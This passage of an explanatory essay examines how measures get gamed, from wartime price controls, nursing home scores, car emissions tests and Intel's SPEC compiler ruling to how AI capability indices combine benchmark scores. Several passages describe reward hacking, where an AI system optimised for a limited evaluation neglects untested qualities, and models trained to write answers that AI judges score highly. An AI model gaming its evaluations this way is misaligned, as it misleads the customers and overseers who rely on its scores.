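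Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model directly to AI benchmarks. The designer of a benchmark chooses how much each question counts, and an AI developer responds by deciding what to improve. For a single question, the best weight is:

weight = social value × improvability / (improvability + risk aversion × noise)

Improvability is how much the score responds to effort, given what the effort costs. Noise is the part of the result that effort doesn't control, such as luck in a training run. If the two terms in the denominator are equal, the question should get half the weight that its social value alone would suggest. In the model, social value depends only on performance on the benchmark's questions, so the model can help a designer weight those questions but can't protect a quality that none of them tests.

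Two other papers examine measures that weight qualities wrongly or leave some out. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than customers' needs justify, and at times give communication and safety too little. Developers who follow the scores invest in the wrong mix. The simulation assumes the mismatch between weights and needs, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the theory to the AI system instead of the company that makes it. It proves that, when resources are limited and an evaluation covers only some qualities, a system optimised for that evaluation will put too little effort into the rest.

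### Other ways for a measure to fail

People often call such failures Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a pattern in past data tends to break down when officials start using it to steer the economy. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

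- **Regressional:** A score is partly ability and partly luck, so anyone who picks the top scorer is also picking good luck. In a simple case where luck varies as much as ability, only about half of the top scorer's lead over the average is real.
- **Extremal:** A relationship that held for ordinary scores breaks down at very high ones. A wind gauge, similarly, can become unreliable in winds stronger than its design allows.
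- **Causal:** Somebody changes the score without changing the ability behind it. A teacher who rewrites a class's grades has not taught the pupils anything.
- **Adversarial:** Somebody with different goals exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the money.

Tailoring by a seller is adversarial because the seller wants revenue, while the statistician wants an accurate index. A regressional gap between measured and actual quality can arise without any such motive. An AI model that performs worse in practice than its benchmark scores suggest may have scored well by chance, so its disappointing performance does not prove tailoring.

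In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish cases where pushing a measure too far is useless from cases where it is harmful. Raising x by 2 and cutting u by 2 is useless because quality doesn't change. If the seller cut u by 3 instead, the measurement would still improve but the product would be about 5% worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that, as optimisation continues, the outcome depends on how the gaps between the measure and the real goal are distributed. Harm is more likely when very large gaps are relatively common.

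### Who gains from a better number?

A television manufacturer has almost nothing to gain from making inflation look lower. Erickson and Pakes's sample contained an average of 234 price observations a month. If each had equal weight, an error of 9.5% in one would lower the television index by about 0.04%. If televisions made up 0.3% of the consumer price index, roughly the share of computers in 2025, the error would lower the whole index by about 0.0001%. Even if the same model were sampled in ten shops, the effect would be tiny. The manufacturer would also get no special benefit, because shoppers don't consult the inflation rate when choosing a television.

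Manufacturers may still favour the features that shoppers compare, as the Mises Wire article argued. If statisticians use the same features, the index will be wrong as a side effect. Rules that fix a price can create a stronger motive. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by Farrell and Shapiro showing that a contract that fixes the price can be worse than no contract, because it weakens the seller's incentive to supply quality.

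An AI developer's position is very different because a capability index publishes a separate score for each model. An improvement in one model's score isn't diluted among hundreds of other products, and customers can use that score to choose between the developer and its rivals. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found a correlation between a model's rank and its commercial adoption.

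More recent data fit that pattern. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) compares rankings from LM Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, with usage on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models from many companies. Models within 150 rating points of the leader accounted for 70% of the text processed in the paper's data. This doesn't prove that a high ranking brings in customers, because a good model would attract both votes and users anyway. OpenRouter also handles only part of AI use. A high score may also help a developer attract investors, which usage data don't measure.

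*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) assumes that a developer is rewarded only for coming first. There can be several first places, since customers may look separately at small models or at models with downloadable weights. A developer then has a reason to enter models that could never win the main ranking. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), developers also have a reason to influence benchmark design so that the tests favour what their models already do well. That incentive grows as more money and regulation depend on the scores.

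A developer has to weigh these gains against the effort of raising the score. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many parts of a benchmark a developer would have to include in a model's training data to reach first place. They compared 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The median was 13 tasks if the ranking used average scores, and 22 if it used the average share of rivals that a model beat on each task. The calculation assumes that training on a task's data is enough to put the model at the top for that task, and it does not estimate how much developers actually game rankings.

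Even a seller with a strong motive to raise its scores may not gain by neglecting untested qualities. Some work, such as training a model on more and better data, can improve tested and untested abilities together. Work on the format of one benchmark is more likely to take staff and computing power away from other improvements. The seller's gain also depends on what customers can observe. A company that has used a model for months will know about weaknesses that no benchmark covers, but a new customer choosing between twenty models may have little to go on except their scores.

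## Have sellers tailored products to official measures?

During the Second World War, American manufacturers and landlords changed what they sold to get round legal maximum prices, not the price index. In May 1942 the government froze the prices of most consumer goods at their March levels. A shirt maker facing rising cotton prices could no longer charge more for the same shirt, but could still sell a thinner one at the old price.

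The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumers' Prices in the United States, 1942-48* (1949) reports that by the middle of 1942, clothes and blankets contained less wool, cotton fabrics had fewer threads and shoes had cheaper leather, mostly with no cut in price. Some landlords put off repairs. Price controls also squeezed profit margins. Margins on cheap goods had often been below average already, so manufacturers moved production to more expensive lines. The cheapest shoes, shirts, work clothes and children's clothes sometimes vanished, and lower-priced cars had not come back by the end of 1948.

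Quality also fell because the armed forces needed wool, leather and metal, and the government ordered manufacturers to use less of them. Some cloth was therefore thinner because manufacturers were following these orders, not evading price ceilings. Officials tried using standard quality labels to enforce the ceilings, which would have made hidden cuts in quality easier to spot. Businesses objected so strongly that Congress restricted the practice in 1943.

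### How much did the wartime index miss?

The unions' complaints about the index came from a cap on wages. In July 1942 the National War Labor Board, which settled wage disputes, allowed steelworkers a 15% increase to match the rise in the index since January 1941. That figure became the limit for every industry. By January 1944 the index had risen by 23% and the cap was still 15%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' history of the episode. The unions argued that prices had risen by far more than 23%.

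The Bureau's price collectors did catch some of the deterioration. When a box of corn flakes shrank from 8 ounces to 6 and the price stayed the same, the index recorded a price increase, equivalent to 33% an ounce. The Bureau also had a rule for cheap lines that disappeared. If a shop sold shirts at 1 dollar and 1.50 dollars and then dropped the cheaper one, the Bureau compared the remaining shirt's price with the earlier average of 1.25 dollars and recorded a 20% rise.

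Thinner cloth was harder to deal with because the Bureau could not value what the customer had lost. From March 1943 to March 1945, it assumed that a cheaper replacement was also worse. If a shop replaced a $2 shirt with one at $1.80, the index showed no change instead of a 10% fall. But if the inferior shirt also cost $2, the index still showed no change, even though customers got less for their money. Substitutes commonly sold at the same price as the originals, so the index missed much of the deterioration.

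In March 1944 the head of the War Labor Board asked three economists, Wesley Mitchell, Simon Kuznets and Margaret Reid, to judge between the unions and the Bureau. The Mitchell Committee concluded in June that accurate reports of every price and full allowance for quality would have raised the index for December 1943 by at most 3 to 4 points. The unions' figure was 20 points above the official one, so errors in reported prices and quality adjustment could explain at most about a fifth of the gap. The committee thought many people were confusing the cost of a fixed standard of living with the cost of a rising one.

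The wartime reviews also produced estimates for the separate sources of error:

| Source of error, to the end of 1943 | Estimated amount missing |
|---|---|
| Worse quality of clothing | 4 to 5% of the clothing index |
| Worse quality of house furnishings | 7 to 9% of the furnishings index |
| Worse quality of food | 1 to 3% of the food index |
| Fewer special sales and mark-downs | About 0.5% of the whole index |
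| Prices that shops under-reported, mainly on the black market | 0.25 to 0.5% of the whole index |
| Customers forced to buy more expensive lines | 0.06 to 0.11 points on the whole index |

These are informed judgements, not measurements. *The Consumers' Price Index* (Lehman, 1949) quotes the committee as writing, "We know no satisfactory way of measuring changes in 'real prices'". By real prices the committee meant the price of a given amount of usefulness, and Mises would have agreed that nobody could measure it. The presidential committee that received the report accepted an allowance of 3 to 4 points but thought the methods behind it unsuitable for an official index. The Bureau therefore did not adjust its figures, but added to each monthly release a warning about lower quality and missing cheap goods.

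By September 1945 the government's estimate of the hidden increase had reached about 5 points. Most of it reversed once goods were plentiful and the controls had gone, because manufacturers restored the old quality. The index missed much of that improvement too, so after understating inflation during the war, it probably overstated it afterward.

The episode fits the theory that a fixed price weakens a seller's incentive to supply quality. It also shows that economy-wide cuts in quality can distort an index by several points. But the sellers cut quality to protect their margins, not to influence the index.

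### New models, carmakers' figures and French sausages

In peacetime a seller has even less reason to design a product for the inflation statistics, because one product barely moves the index. A manufacturer that wanted to tailor a product to a hedonic formula would also have to guess whether the product was in the sample, because the Bureau keeps the sample confidential. The wartime unions and the Austrian critics both had good reason to publicise any product designed for the index, but neither described one.

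Some ordinary business practices do distort the statistics, however, such as delaying a price increase until a new model launches. Suppose a washing machine sells for 500 dollars and its replacement, with improvements worth 20 dollars, sells for 550. The old price plus the value of the improvements is 520 dollars, so the like-for-like price has risen by 30 dollars, or 5.8%. If the statistician treats the new machine as an unrelated product, none of that rise enters the index.

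Under wartime price controls, sellers brought out some new brands at higher prices to get round the ceilings, so the authorities tried to limit new styles and models. Without controls, manufacturers have simpler reasons to raise prices when they launch a new model. Customers find it harder to object when they can't compare the new model directly with the old one, and a launch is a convenient time to print new price lists. None of this requires manufacturers to favour measured features over unmeasured ones.

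Carmakers influenced the index more directly through the cost figures they gave the Bureau. If a car's price goes up from 20,000 to 20,800 dollars and the manufacturer reports that 600 dollars of the increase paid for better equipment, the index records a rise of about 1%. If the true figure was 300 dollars, the index should have recorded about 2.5%. Jack Triplett recalled that carmakers tried to attribute too much of their price increases to quality, but his recollection doesn't show how often they succeeded.

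This is gaming in Kleinberg and Raghavan's sense, because the car stays the same. The motive was probably public relations, since a company that has just raised its prices would rather tell people they are paying for improvements.

The best-documented attempt to steer a price index came from a government. French law in the 1950s tied the minimum wage to the official price index, so a rise in the index could force wages up. In 1956 the index covered 213 items, including sausages, red wine, coal and linoleum. Time's *The Price of Napoleons* reported that Guy Mollet's government was manipulating the prices of those items to keep the index fairly steady while most other prices shot up. The minimum monthly budget for a Parisian family of four had risen 11% since January, from $188 to $209.

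Unlike an individual manufacturer, the French government knew which items counted, could influence their prices, and had a strong financial interest in the total. Holding down 213 prices was also easier than stopping inflation. This supports the Austrian critics' suspicion of governments better than the American evidence does, but it had nothing to do with quality adjustment, because the government could manipulate the index without the statistical office misjudging any product.

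French indices had already been misleading for a different reason. From 1938 to 1949 they recorded only state-controlled prices, but much of daily life depended on a vast black market, so even accurate records of those prices could give a poor picture of what people paid. *The many prices of war and occupation* (Baubeau and Teixeira, 2026) presents a new index that includes both controlled and black-market prices.

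### Nursing homes with published scores

Sellers have much more to gain when an official measure scores them by name. In April 2002 the agency that runs Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began to publish scores for individual nursing homes in six states, and in November it extended the scheme to the whole country. The scores included the share of residents who were bedridden, had bladder or bowel problems, or needed help with daily activities. Phone calls to the agency about nursing homes then more than doubled, and visits to its web pages on nursing home quality rose tenfold.

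In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that nursing homes improved on the qualities included in the published scores and got worse on those left out. The scores also began to affect which homes people chose. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they devoted to quality. They seem to have moved effort from one kind of care to another, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of the teacher would predict.

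Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, asks whether nonprofit homes behaved any better. It covers 5,434 homes that state inspectors visited between January and September 2002. Inspectors check about 190 aspects of each home and issue a citation for any that fall below the minimum standard. Most of those aspects weren't in the new scores, so Lu could use the citations as a separate measure of the care that the scores left out.

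She compared homes inspected before and after April in the six early states, then compared that difference with the one in states where publication had not yet begun. This removes the effect of nationwide changes, such as a general tightening of inspections. She left out states that already had their own report cards. Before April, the number of citations had followed a similar trend in both groups of states.

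After publication began, the share of residents with bladder or bowel problems fell by about one percentage point against an average of 4.6%, a reduction of more than a fifth. The share who were bedridden also fell. Other published measures, including depression and the need for help with daily activities, hardly changed. Lu suggests that homes put less effort into measures that are expensive to improve or that matter less to customers. The need for help may also have changed little because even the best nursing can't make some very frail residents independent.

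At the same time, inspectors issued about 1.2 more citations per visit. The increase came from areas such as residents' quality of life and the running of the home. Citations for aspects of nursing care that the scores omitted did not change. Lu's explanation is that work on the reported care also improves some unreported care, but leaves nurses less time for other tasks. The two effects may have cancelled out in nursing care, while the loss of time seems to have outweighed the benefit in the other areas.

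Nonprofit homes responded just as strongly as for-profit ones, so a seller can favour what is measured without being driven by profit. Charities also want to fill their beds, and nonprofits that depended more on donations tended to do worse on the unreported aspects.

Lu does not claim that care became worse overall. If the published measures are the ones that matter most for residents' health, moving nurses' time towards them may be a good use of limited staff. Her data also cover only the first few months of the scheme and include only six early states, so a local change in one or two of them could have affected the results.

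Rachel Werner and her colleagues found less harm. They reported in 2009 that unreported care generally improved along with reported care after the scores appeared. The gains were largest in homes that did well on the published measures, while unreported care in low-scoring homes stayed the same or got worse. Improvements in the two kinds of care therefore seem to have reinforced each other in many homes, but not all.

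*Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu* (2023), a statement to a US Senate committee, names two main dangers of publishing nursing home scores: "teaching to the test" and the risk that homes might choose healthier patients. Lu also said that published ratings affect demand and so give homes a reason to improve. The evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that publishing some qualities can lead sellers to neglect certain others. It does not show that publishing usually makes the whole service worse.

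The inspections are also an imperfect check. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that homes respond strongly to an inspection and that nearly all of the improvement disappears as soon as the inspection ends. The inspectors' ratings therefore make everyday care look better than it is, but they still help show which homes are better. This doesn't overturn Lu's findings unless the new scores changed how homes prepared for the visits, because inspectors visited every home in her comparison.

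Homes can also improve some of their scores without changing the care, because the quality measures in the current five-star rating system depend largely on what homes report about themselves. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites research that found substantial nationwide underreporting of at least some problems. Government investigators have also compared homes' reports with medical records and found large inconsistencies, though mostly in small samples.

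### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

A European Union law adopted in 2009 limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells, and manufacturers that exceed their limit pay a fine. The official emissions figure for each model comes from a laboratory test. A manufacturer can lower this figure by building a more efficient car, but also by preparing the test car carefully and using every tolerance the rules allow.

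A petrol or diesel car's carbon dioxide emissions depend almost entirely on how much fuel it burns, so fuel purchases provide an independent check on the official figure. In a 2021 paper, the economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee compared official fuel consumption with fuel-card records from Dutch drivers. The gap between official and actual consumption widened sharply after the European limits came in. Drivers had always used more fuel than the laboratory figure suggested, so the growth of the gap is better evidence of gaming than its size.

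Reynaert and Sallee also examined whether the gaming hurt car buyers. Buyers who trusted the official figures could choose the wrong car and pay more for fuel than they expected. But gaming the figures cost carmakers less than improving the cars, and competition passed part of the saving on to buyers through lower prices. In most of their simulations, the lower prices outweighed the losses, so buyers as a group gained despite being misled. The main harm was to climate policy, which reduced emissions less than the official figures implied.

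The European Union introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017, and since 2021 new cars have had to carry meters that record their fuel use. In March 2024 the European Commission published the first results, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory. Plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a battery or petrol, emitted about 3.5 times their official figures.

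Drivers, as well as manufacturers, are responsible for that last gap. The official figure for a plug-in hybrid assumes that the owner charges it often and does much of the driving on electricity, and many owners don't. Carmakers had a reason to sell more of these cars while the formula was so generous, and selling more for that reason is a form of tailoring. But the meter readings can't separate the effect of the makers' choices from that of drivers who never plug in.

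### Processors and phones

Around the year 2000, many people compared computer processors by their clock speed, which is the number of cycles a processor completes each second. A processor's actual speed also depends on how much work it does in each cycle. A processor with a 50% faster clock that does 25% less work per cycle is only 12.5% faster overall.

Intel's Pentium 4, launched in November 2000, split each instruction into more and shorter steps than the Pentium III did. This allowed a much faster clock but reduced the work done per cycle. When reviewers timed real programs, the first Pentium 4s, at 1.4 and 1.5 gigahertz, were sometimes slower than a 1-gigahertz Pentium III. Intel's rival AMD responded by giving its processors model numbers that suggested their performance instead of their clock speed.

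This doesn't prove that Intel designed the chip for the advertisements. Its engineers expected clock speeds to keep rising for years, and the design would have looked much better if they had been right. Excess heat ended that plan in the mid-2000s. Still, clock speed is the closest case here to hedonic regression, because economists also used processor speed, among other characteristics, to explain computer prices. A regression fitted to older chips would have overstated the value of the Pentium 4's extra gigahertz.

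Phone makers have raised benchmark scores without changing the hardware. In 2013 reviewers discovered that some Samsung phones detected popular benchmark apps by name and ran their processors in a faster mode while those apps were open. When Ars Technica, a technology news site, renamed a benchmark app on the Galaxy Note 3, the phone no longer detected it and the scores dropped, showing that the faster mode had raised them by up to 20%. Other phone makers used similar tricks.

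### The SPEC ruling on Intel's compiler

Makers of large computers have judged one another's benchmark results for decades through the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium. Companies use results from its CPU 2017 suite to compare servers and workstations. The suite contains 43 benchmarks, each a program that the tester times. In one result published in December 2025 (SPEC, 2025), a server ran 64 copies of the first program in 324 seconds, for a score of 314. The overall score for integer work (calculations with whole numbers) is an average of ten such scores.

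A benchmark result depends on the compiler as well as the processor. A compiler turns the code people write into instructions that a processor can carry out, and a good one makes the same program run faster. Intel makes both compilers and processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*, a score is misleading if the compiler's gains on the benchmark don't carry over to other work of the same kind.

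In February 2024 SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler had been tailored to xalancbmk, a benchmark that converts documents from one format to another. SPEC wrote in a note on the affected results that the compiler specifically improved this benchmark "using a priori knowledge", meaning advance knowledge of the test. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) was an early report of the ruling. A day later, the site's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* raised the count of affected results to more than 2,500, and TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* put it at over 2,600.

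Averaging limits what a company can gain from a single benchmark. SPEC uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. If a compiler made one program run 50% faster and didn't affect the other nine, the overall score would rise by a factor of 1.5 to the power of one tenth, or about 4%. That difference could decide which of two similar servers ranked first in a comparison, even though it would be too small to notice in everyday use, and the company would get the benefit on every processor it tested with that compiler.

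After the ruling, SPEC stopped publishing results that used the disputed optimisation, but it did not ban Intel's compilers. The server in the December 2025 result used a 2024 version of one. Every result lists the compiler version, memory, firmware, operating system and type of cooling, which made it possible to find the affected results among those already published.

Whether tuning was legitimate was a matter of judgement. Every compiler contains optimisations that help some programs more than others, and engineers naturally try their ideas on well-known benchmarks. SPEC objected because this optimisation depended on knowing the test. Customers who ran very similar software might have benefited, but most customers' software would have run no faster despite the higher score.

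### Which cases had an independent check?

In each of these cases, someone rewarded sellers for a good number and left them an easy way to produce one. The wartime price ceilings also fit this pattern, if permission to keep selling at a profit counts as a reward. The cases differ most in whether anyone had a second measurement that the seller had not prepared for.

| Case | Visible measure | Reward | Cheap way to a better figure | Independent measurement |
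|---|---|---|---|---|
| American goods under wartime controls | Price of each article | Legal sales without a loss of margin | Thinner cloth, cheaper leather | None; economists estimated the loss of quality |
| French government, 1956 | Prices of 213 items | Less pressure to raise wages | Holding down those prices | Cost of a family's budget |
| Nursing homes | Published care scores | More residents | Moving nurses' time, or underreporting problems | State inspections, medical records |
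| European cars | Laboratory emissions | Avoiding fines | Careful preparation for the test | Fuel purchases, meters in cars |
| Pentium 4 | Clock speed | Sales | Less work in each cycle | Timed runs of real programs |
| Samsung phones | Benchmark scores | Good reviews | A fast mode for benchmark apps | The same benchmark under another name |
| Intel's compiler | SPEC scores | Server sales | Tuning to one known program | None; SPEC objected to how the compiler worked |

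The table omits peacetime price indices because sellers gain nothing from tailoring products to them. When a measure affected their own revenue or costs, nursing homes responded within months and carmakers in Europe within a few years.

The best checks were hard to prepare for. A carmaker can tune a car for a twenty-minute laboratory test, but can't easily tune it for years of ordinary driving by thousands of owners. The renamed phone benchmark worked because the phone's software couldn't detect it. Nursing home inspections were a weaker check because staff could work harder while the inspectors were in the building.

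These cases can't show how common tailoring is. We know about most of them because someone happened to have another measurement or could take the product apart. Where customers have only the published score, a seller who tailors a product successfully looks the same as one who has improved it.

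## How do AI capability indices turn test scores into one number?

Customers choosing between AI models often start with a capability index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates its index as a weighted average of benchmark scores. The research group Epoch AI instead fits a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty.

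### An average with chosen weights

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changes often as old benchmarks become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, the current version as of late November 2026. This version has nine benchmarks in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total.

| Category | Benchmark | Task | Weight |
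|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects that span several weeks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across several apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs done by typing commands to a computer | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | The same kind of job in five scientific fields | 15% |
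| | CritPt (hard subset) | Problems with numerical, symbolic or code answers | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions: 10% for accuracy, 5% for not making up answers | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult questions, half reasoning and half knowledge | 10% |

Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category, an average of 26.0.

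A developer can use the published weights to calculate how much a higher benchmark score would raise the index. Ten more points on FrontierCode add 1.5 points to the index, while ten more on GDP.pdf add 0.5. A benchmark's effect on the ranking also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. If every leading model scored between 80 and 82% on FrontierCode, which has a 15% weight, their results on it could separate them by only 0.3 index points.

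For AA-Briefcase, the publisher's choice of scale acts as a second weight. The test's results are Elo ratings, as used in chess, so Artificial Analysis converts them to a range from 0 to 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A gain of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same gain add 1.5 points.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

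An average is only fair if every model has taken the same tests. Few people still run the benchmarks of 2023 on new models, and the models of 2023 would score close to zero on many of today's. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by borrowing from item response theory, which researchers in education developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same basic formula:

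logit(score) = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

The score is a number between 0 and 1, and its logit is the natural logarithm of score / (1 − score). The logit is 0 for a score of 50%, about 1 for 73% and about 2 for 88%. Ability is a single number for each AI model. Difficulty is a single number for each benchmark, equal to the ability a model would need to score 50% on it. Discrimination, which Epoch calls the slope, is how sharply a benchmark's scores rise with ability.

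Suppose two benchmarks both have a discrimination of 1, and model A scores 73% on the first and 50% on the second. The second benchmark must be harder by 1 unit. Model B has taken only the second benchmark and scored 73%, so its ability is 1 unit above A's. The formula predicts that B would score 88% on the first benchmark. With hundreds of models and dozens of benchmarks, usually no set of values matches every score exactly, so the statistician looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that fit the scores best overall.

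Because ability has no natural unit, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. A model needs to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, but about 35 points to do so on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can separate models over a wider range.

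Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that a single number could capture what a model can do, though they write that it can't fully do so. In their data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the two developers were optimising for different things. The index averages over such differences, so two models with the same number can be good at different work.

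They also checked the scale against time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median individual benchmark with enough data explained 62%. This was good evidence that combining benchmarks helps. The check would be less independent today, because time horizons from the evaluation group METR are now one of the index's inputs.

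### What is one better score worth?

An index might combine ten benchmarks that have equal weight, a discrimination of 1 and difficulties that are already known. If a developer raises a model's score on one benchmark while the other nine scores stay the same, and the formula's errors are equally large at every logit, the model's estimated ability rises by a tenth of the change in that score's logit.

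| Change in one score | Gain in a plain average | Gain in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 80% | 1 point | 0.054 |
| 90% to 95% | 0.5 points | 0.075 |
| 99% to 100% | 0.1 points | 0.231 |

Going from 70% to 80% raises the logit from 0.847 to 1.386, a difference of 0.539, and a tenth of that is 0.054. Going from 90% to 95% is half as large a step in percentage points but raises the logit by 0.747, because it halves the share of mistakes. The logit of a perfect score is infinite, so the last row needs a convention. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which fits this form of the equation to build a price index for AI services, counts 100% as 99.9%, as does Epoch.

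Under this version of the formula, a developer gains most by improving benchmark scores that are already nearly perfect. That would be a perverse incentive, because gains in the last few per cent may reflect mislabelled questions or luck.

Epoch's fitting rule reduces the problem by giving less influence to scores near 0 and 100%. It assumes that these scores vary less at random than scores near 50%, but a model's ability also affects them much less. By Epoch's formulas, when the expected score rises from 50% to 95%, the random variation shrinks to 44% of its former size and the effect of ability shrinks to 19%. One result at 95% therefore leaves about 2.3 times as much uncertainty about the model's ability as one at 50%.

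In the ten-benchmark example, suppose the other nine scores are around 50% and all ten benchmarks are equally noisy. Under Epoch's rule, going from 70% to 80% would then add roughly 0.045 to estimated ability, and going from 90% to 95% only about 0.028, so the order reverses. If all ten scores were already near 90%, none of the others would be more informative, so gains near the top would still count for a lot. Epoch limits this by including a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

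The 2025 paper discounted high scores even more. Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to the raw scores by least squares, which implicitly assumes the same random variation at every score. Under that assumption, a score of 95% leaves 5.3 times as much uncertainty as a score of 50%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gets nearly the same ratio from a toy model of Epoch's data. In the toy model, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, determines an AI model's index value to within 0.75 points either way, while a score of 95% determines it to within 4 points.

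### Where can a developer influence the result?

A developer can affect an index before the scores are combined, for instance by not publishing a bad result. Artificial Analysis prevents this by running its nine benchmarks itself. Epoch AI runs only 13 of the 59 benchmarks in its *Included benchmarks* list. It takes scores for 32 others from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' own reports for the remaining 14, which are mostly older benchmarks.

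The formula ignores missing scores, so a developer can raise its model's estimated ability by withholding a bad result. If nine benchmarks each imply an ability of 2 and a tenth implies 1, the estimate is 1.9 when all ten scores are public and 2.0 when the developer withholds the tenth. That gain of 0.1 is nearly twice what the developer would get from raising a score from 70% to 80%. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose flattering results to publish, and says its own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce the effect because they report results whatever the outcome.

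The scores that developers report matter most where the scale links older models to newer ones. Zhu counted 4,605 scores in Epoch's public database. Developers had supplied 26% of them, Epoch 23% and outside leaderboards 34%, and the rest had no clear source. Developers had supplied 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks that Zhu used to link the two generations.

A model's score also depends on who runs the test. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Epoch AI ran the same benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings, but couldn't trace the exact cause because testers often don't publish their prompts.

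The test setup can matter far more than that. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In the standard setup, every AI model uses the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported in summer 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% this way, because the setup discarded the model's reasoning after each move.

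OpenAI objected that commercial developers design the software around a model to suit that model. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a test in which the company kept its model's reasoning from move to move and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair.

By September ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of result. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's features. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

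Both figures are legitimate. A customer who uses OpenAI's own tools will get something like the adapted setup, while someone who wants to compare models under identical conditions needs the standard one. But comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is misleading. ARC Prize's *Results* puts both in a single ARC-AGI-3 column, where OpenAI's score rises from 7.78% in July, on the standard setup, to 99.95% in September, on the adapted one. On the standard setup alone, it rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

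Neither index included ARC-AGI-3 in autumn 2026. If it were one of the ten benchmarks in the example, replacing a score of 70.3% with 100% would add 3 points to a plain average and 0.60 to estimated ability. That gain in estimated ability is about eleven times the gain from raising a score from 70% to 80%.

Artificial Analysis keeps most settings the same for every model, but leaves some to the developer. It uses the developer's recommended temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and allows reasoning models as much output as their developers permit. AI models also grade some of the work. AA-Briefcase uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, partly so that the judge doesn't always come from the same company as the model being graded. A developer could still train its model to write answers that such judges score highly, and Mowshowitz has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra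 is very good at writing them.

The last lever is the reasoning budget, or how much computation a model may use before it answers. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at the maximum. Epoch takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across these settings to capture the upper end of what the model can do, so a customer who pays for the low setting gets a weaker model than the index suggests. Taking the best of several noisy results also favours models tested at more settings, since each extra run is another chance of a lucky score.

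### Who decides what counts?

The weights in a hedonic regression come from market prices, so they depend partly on how much buyers value each characteristic, as well as on sellers' costs and markups.

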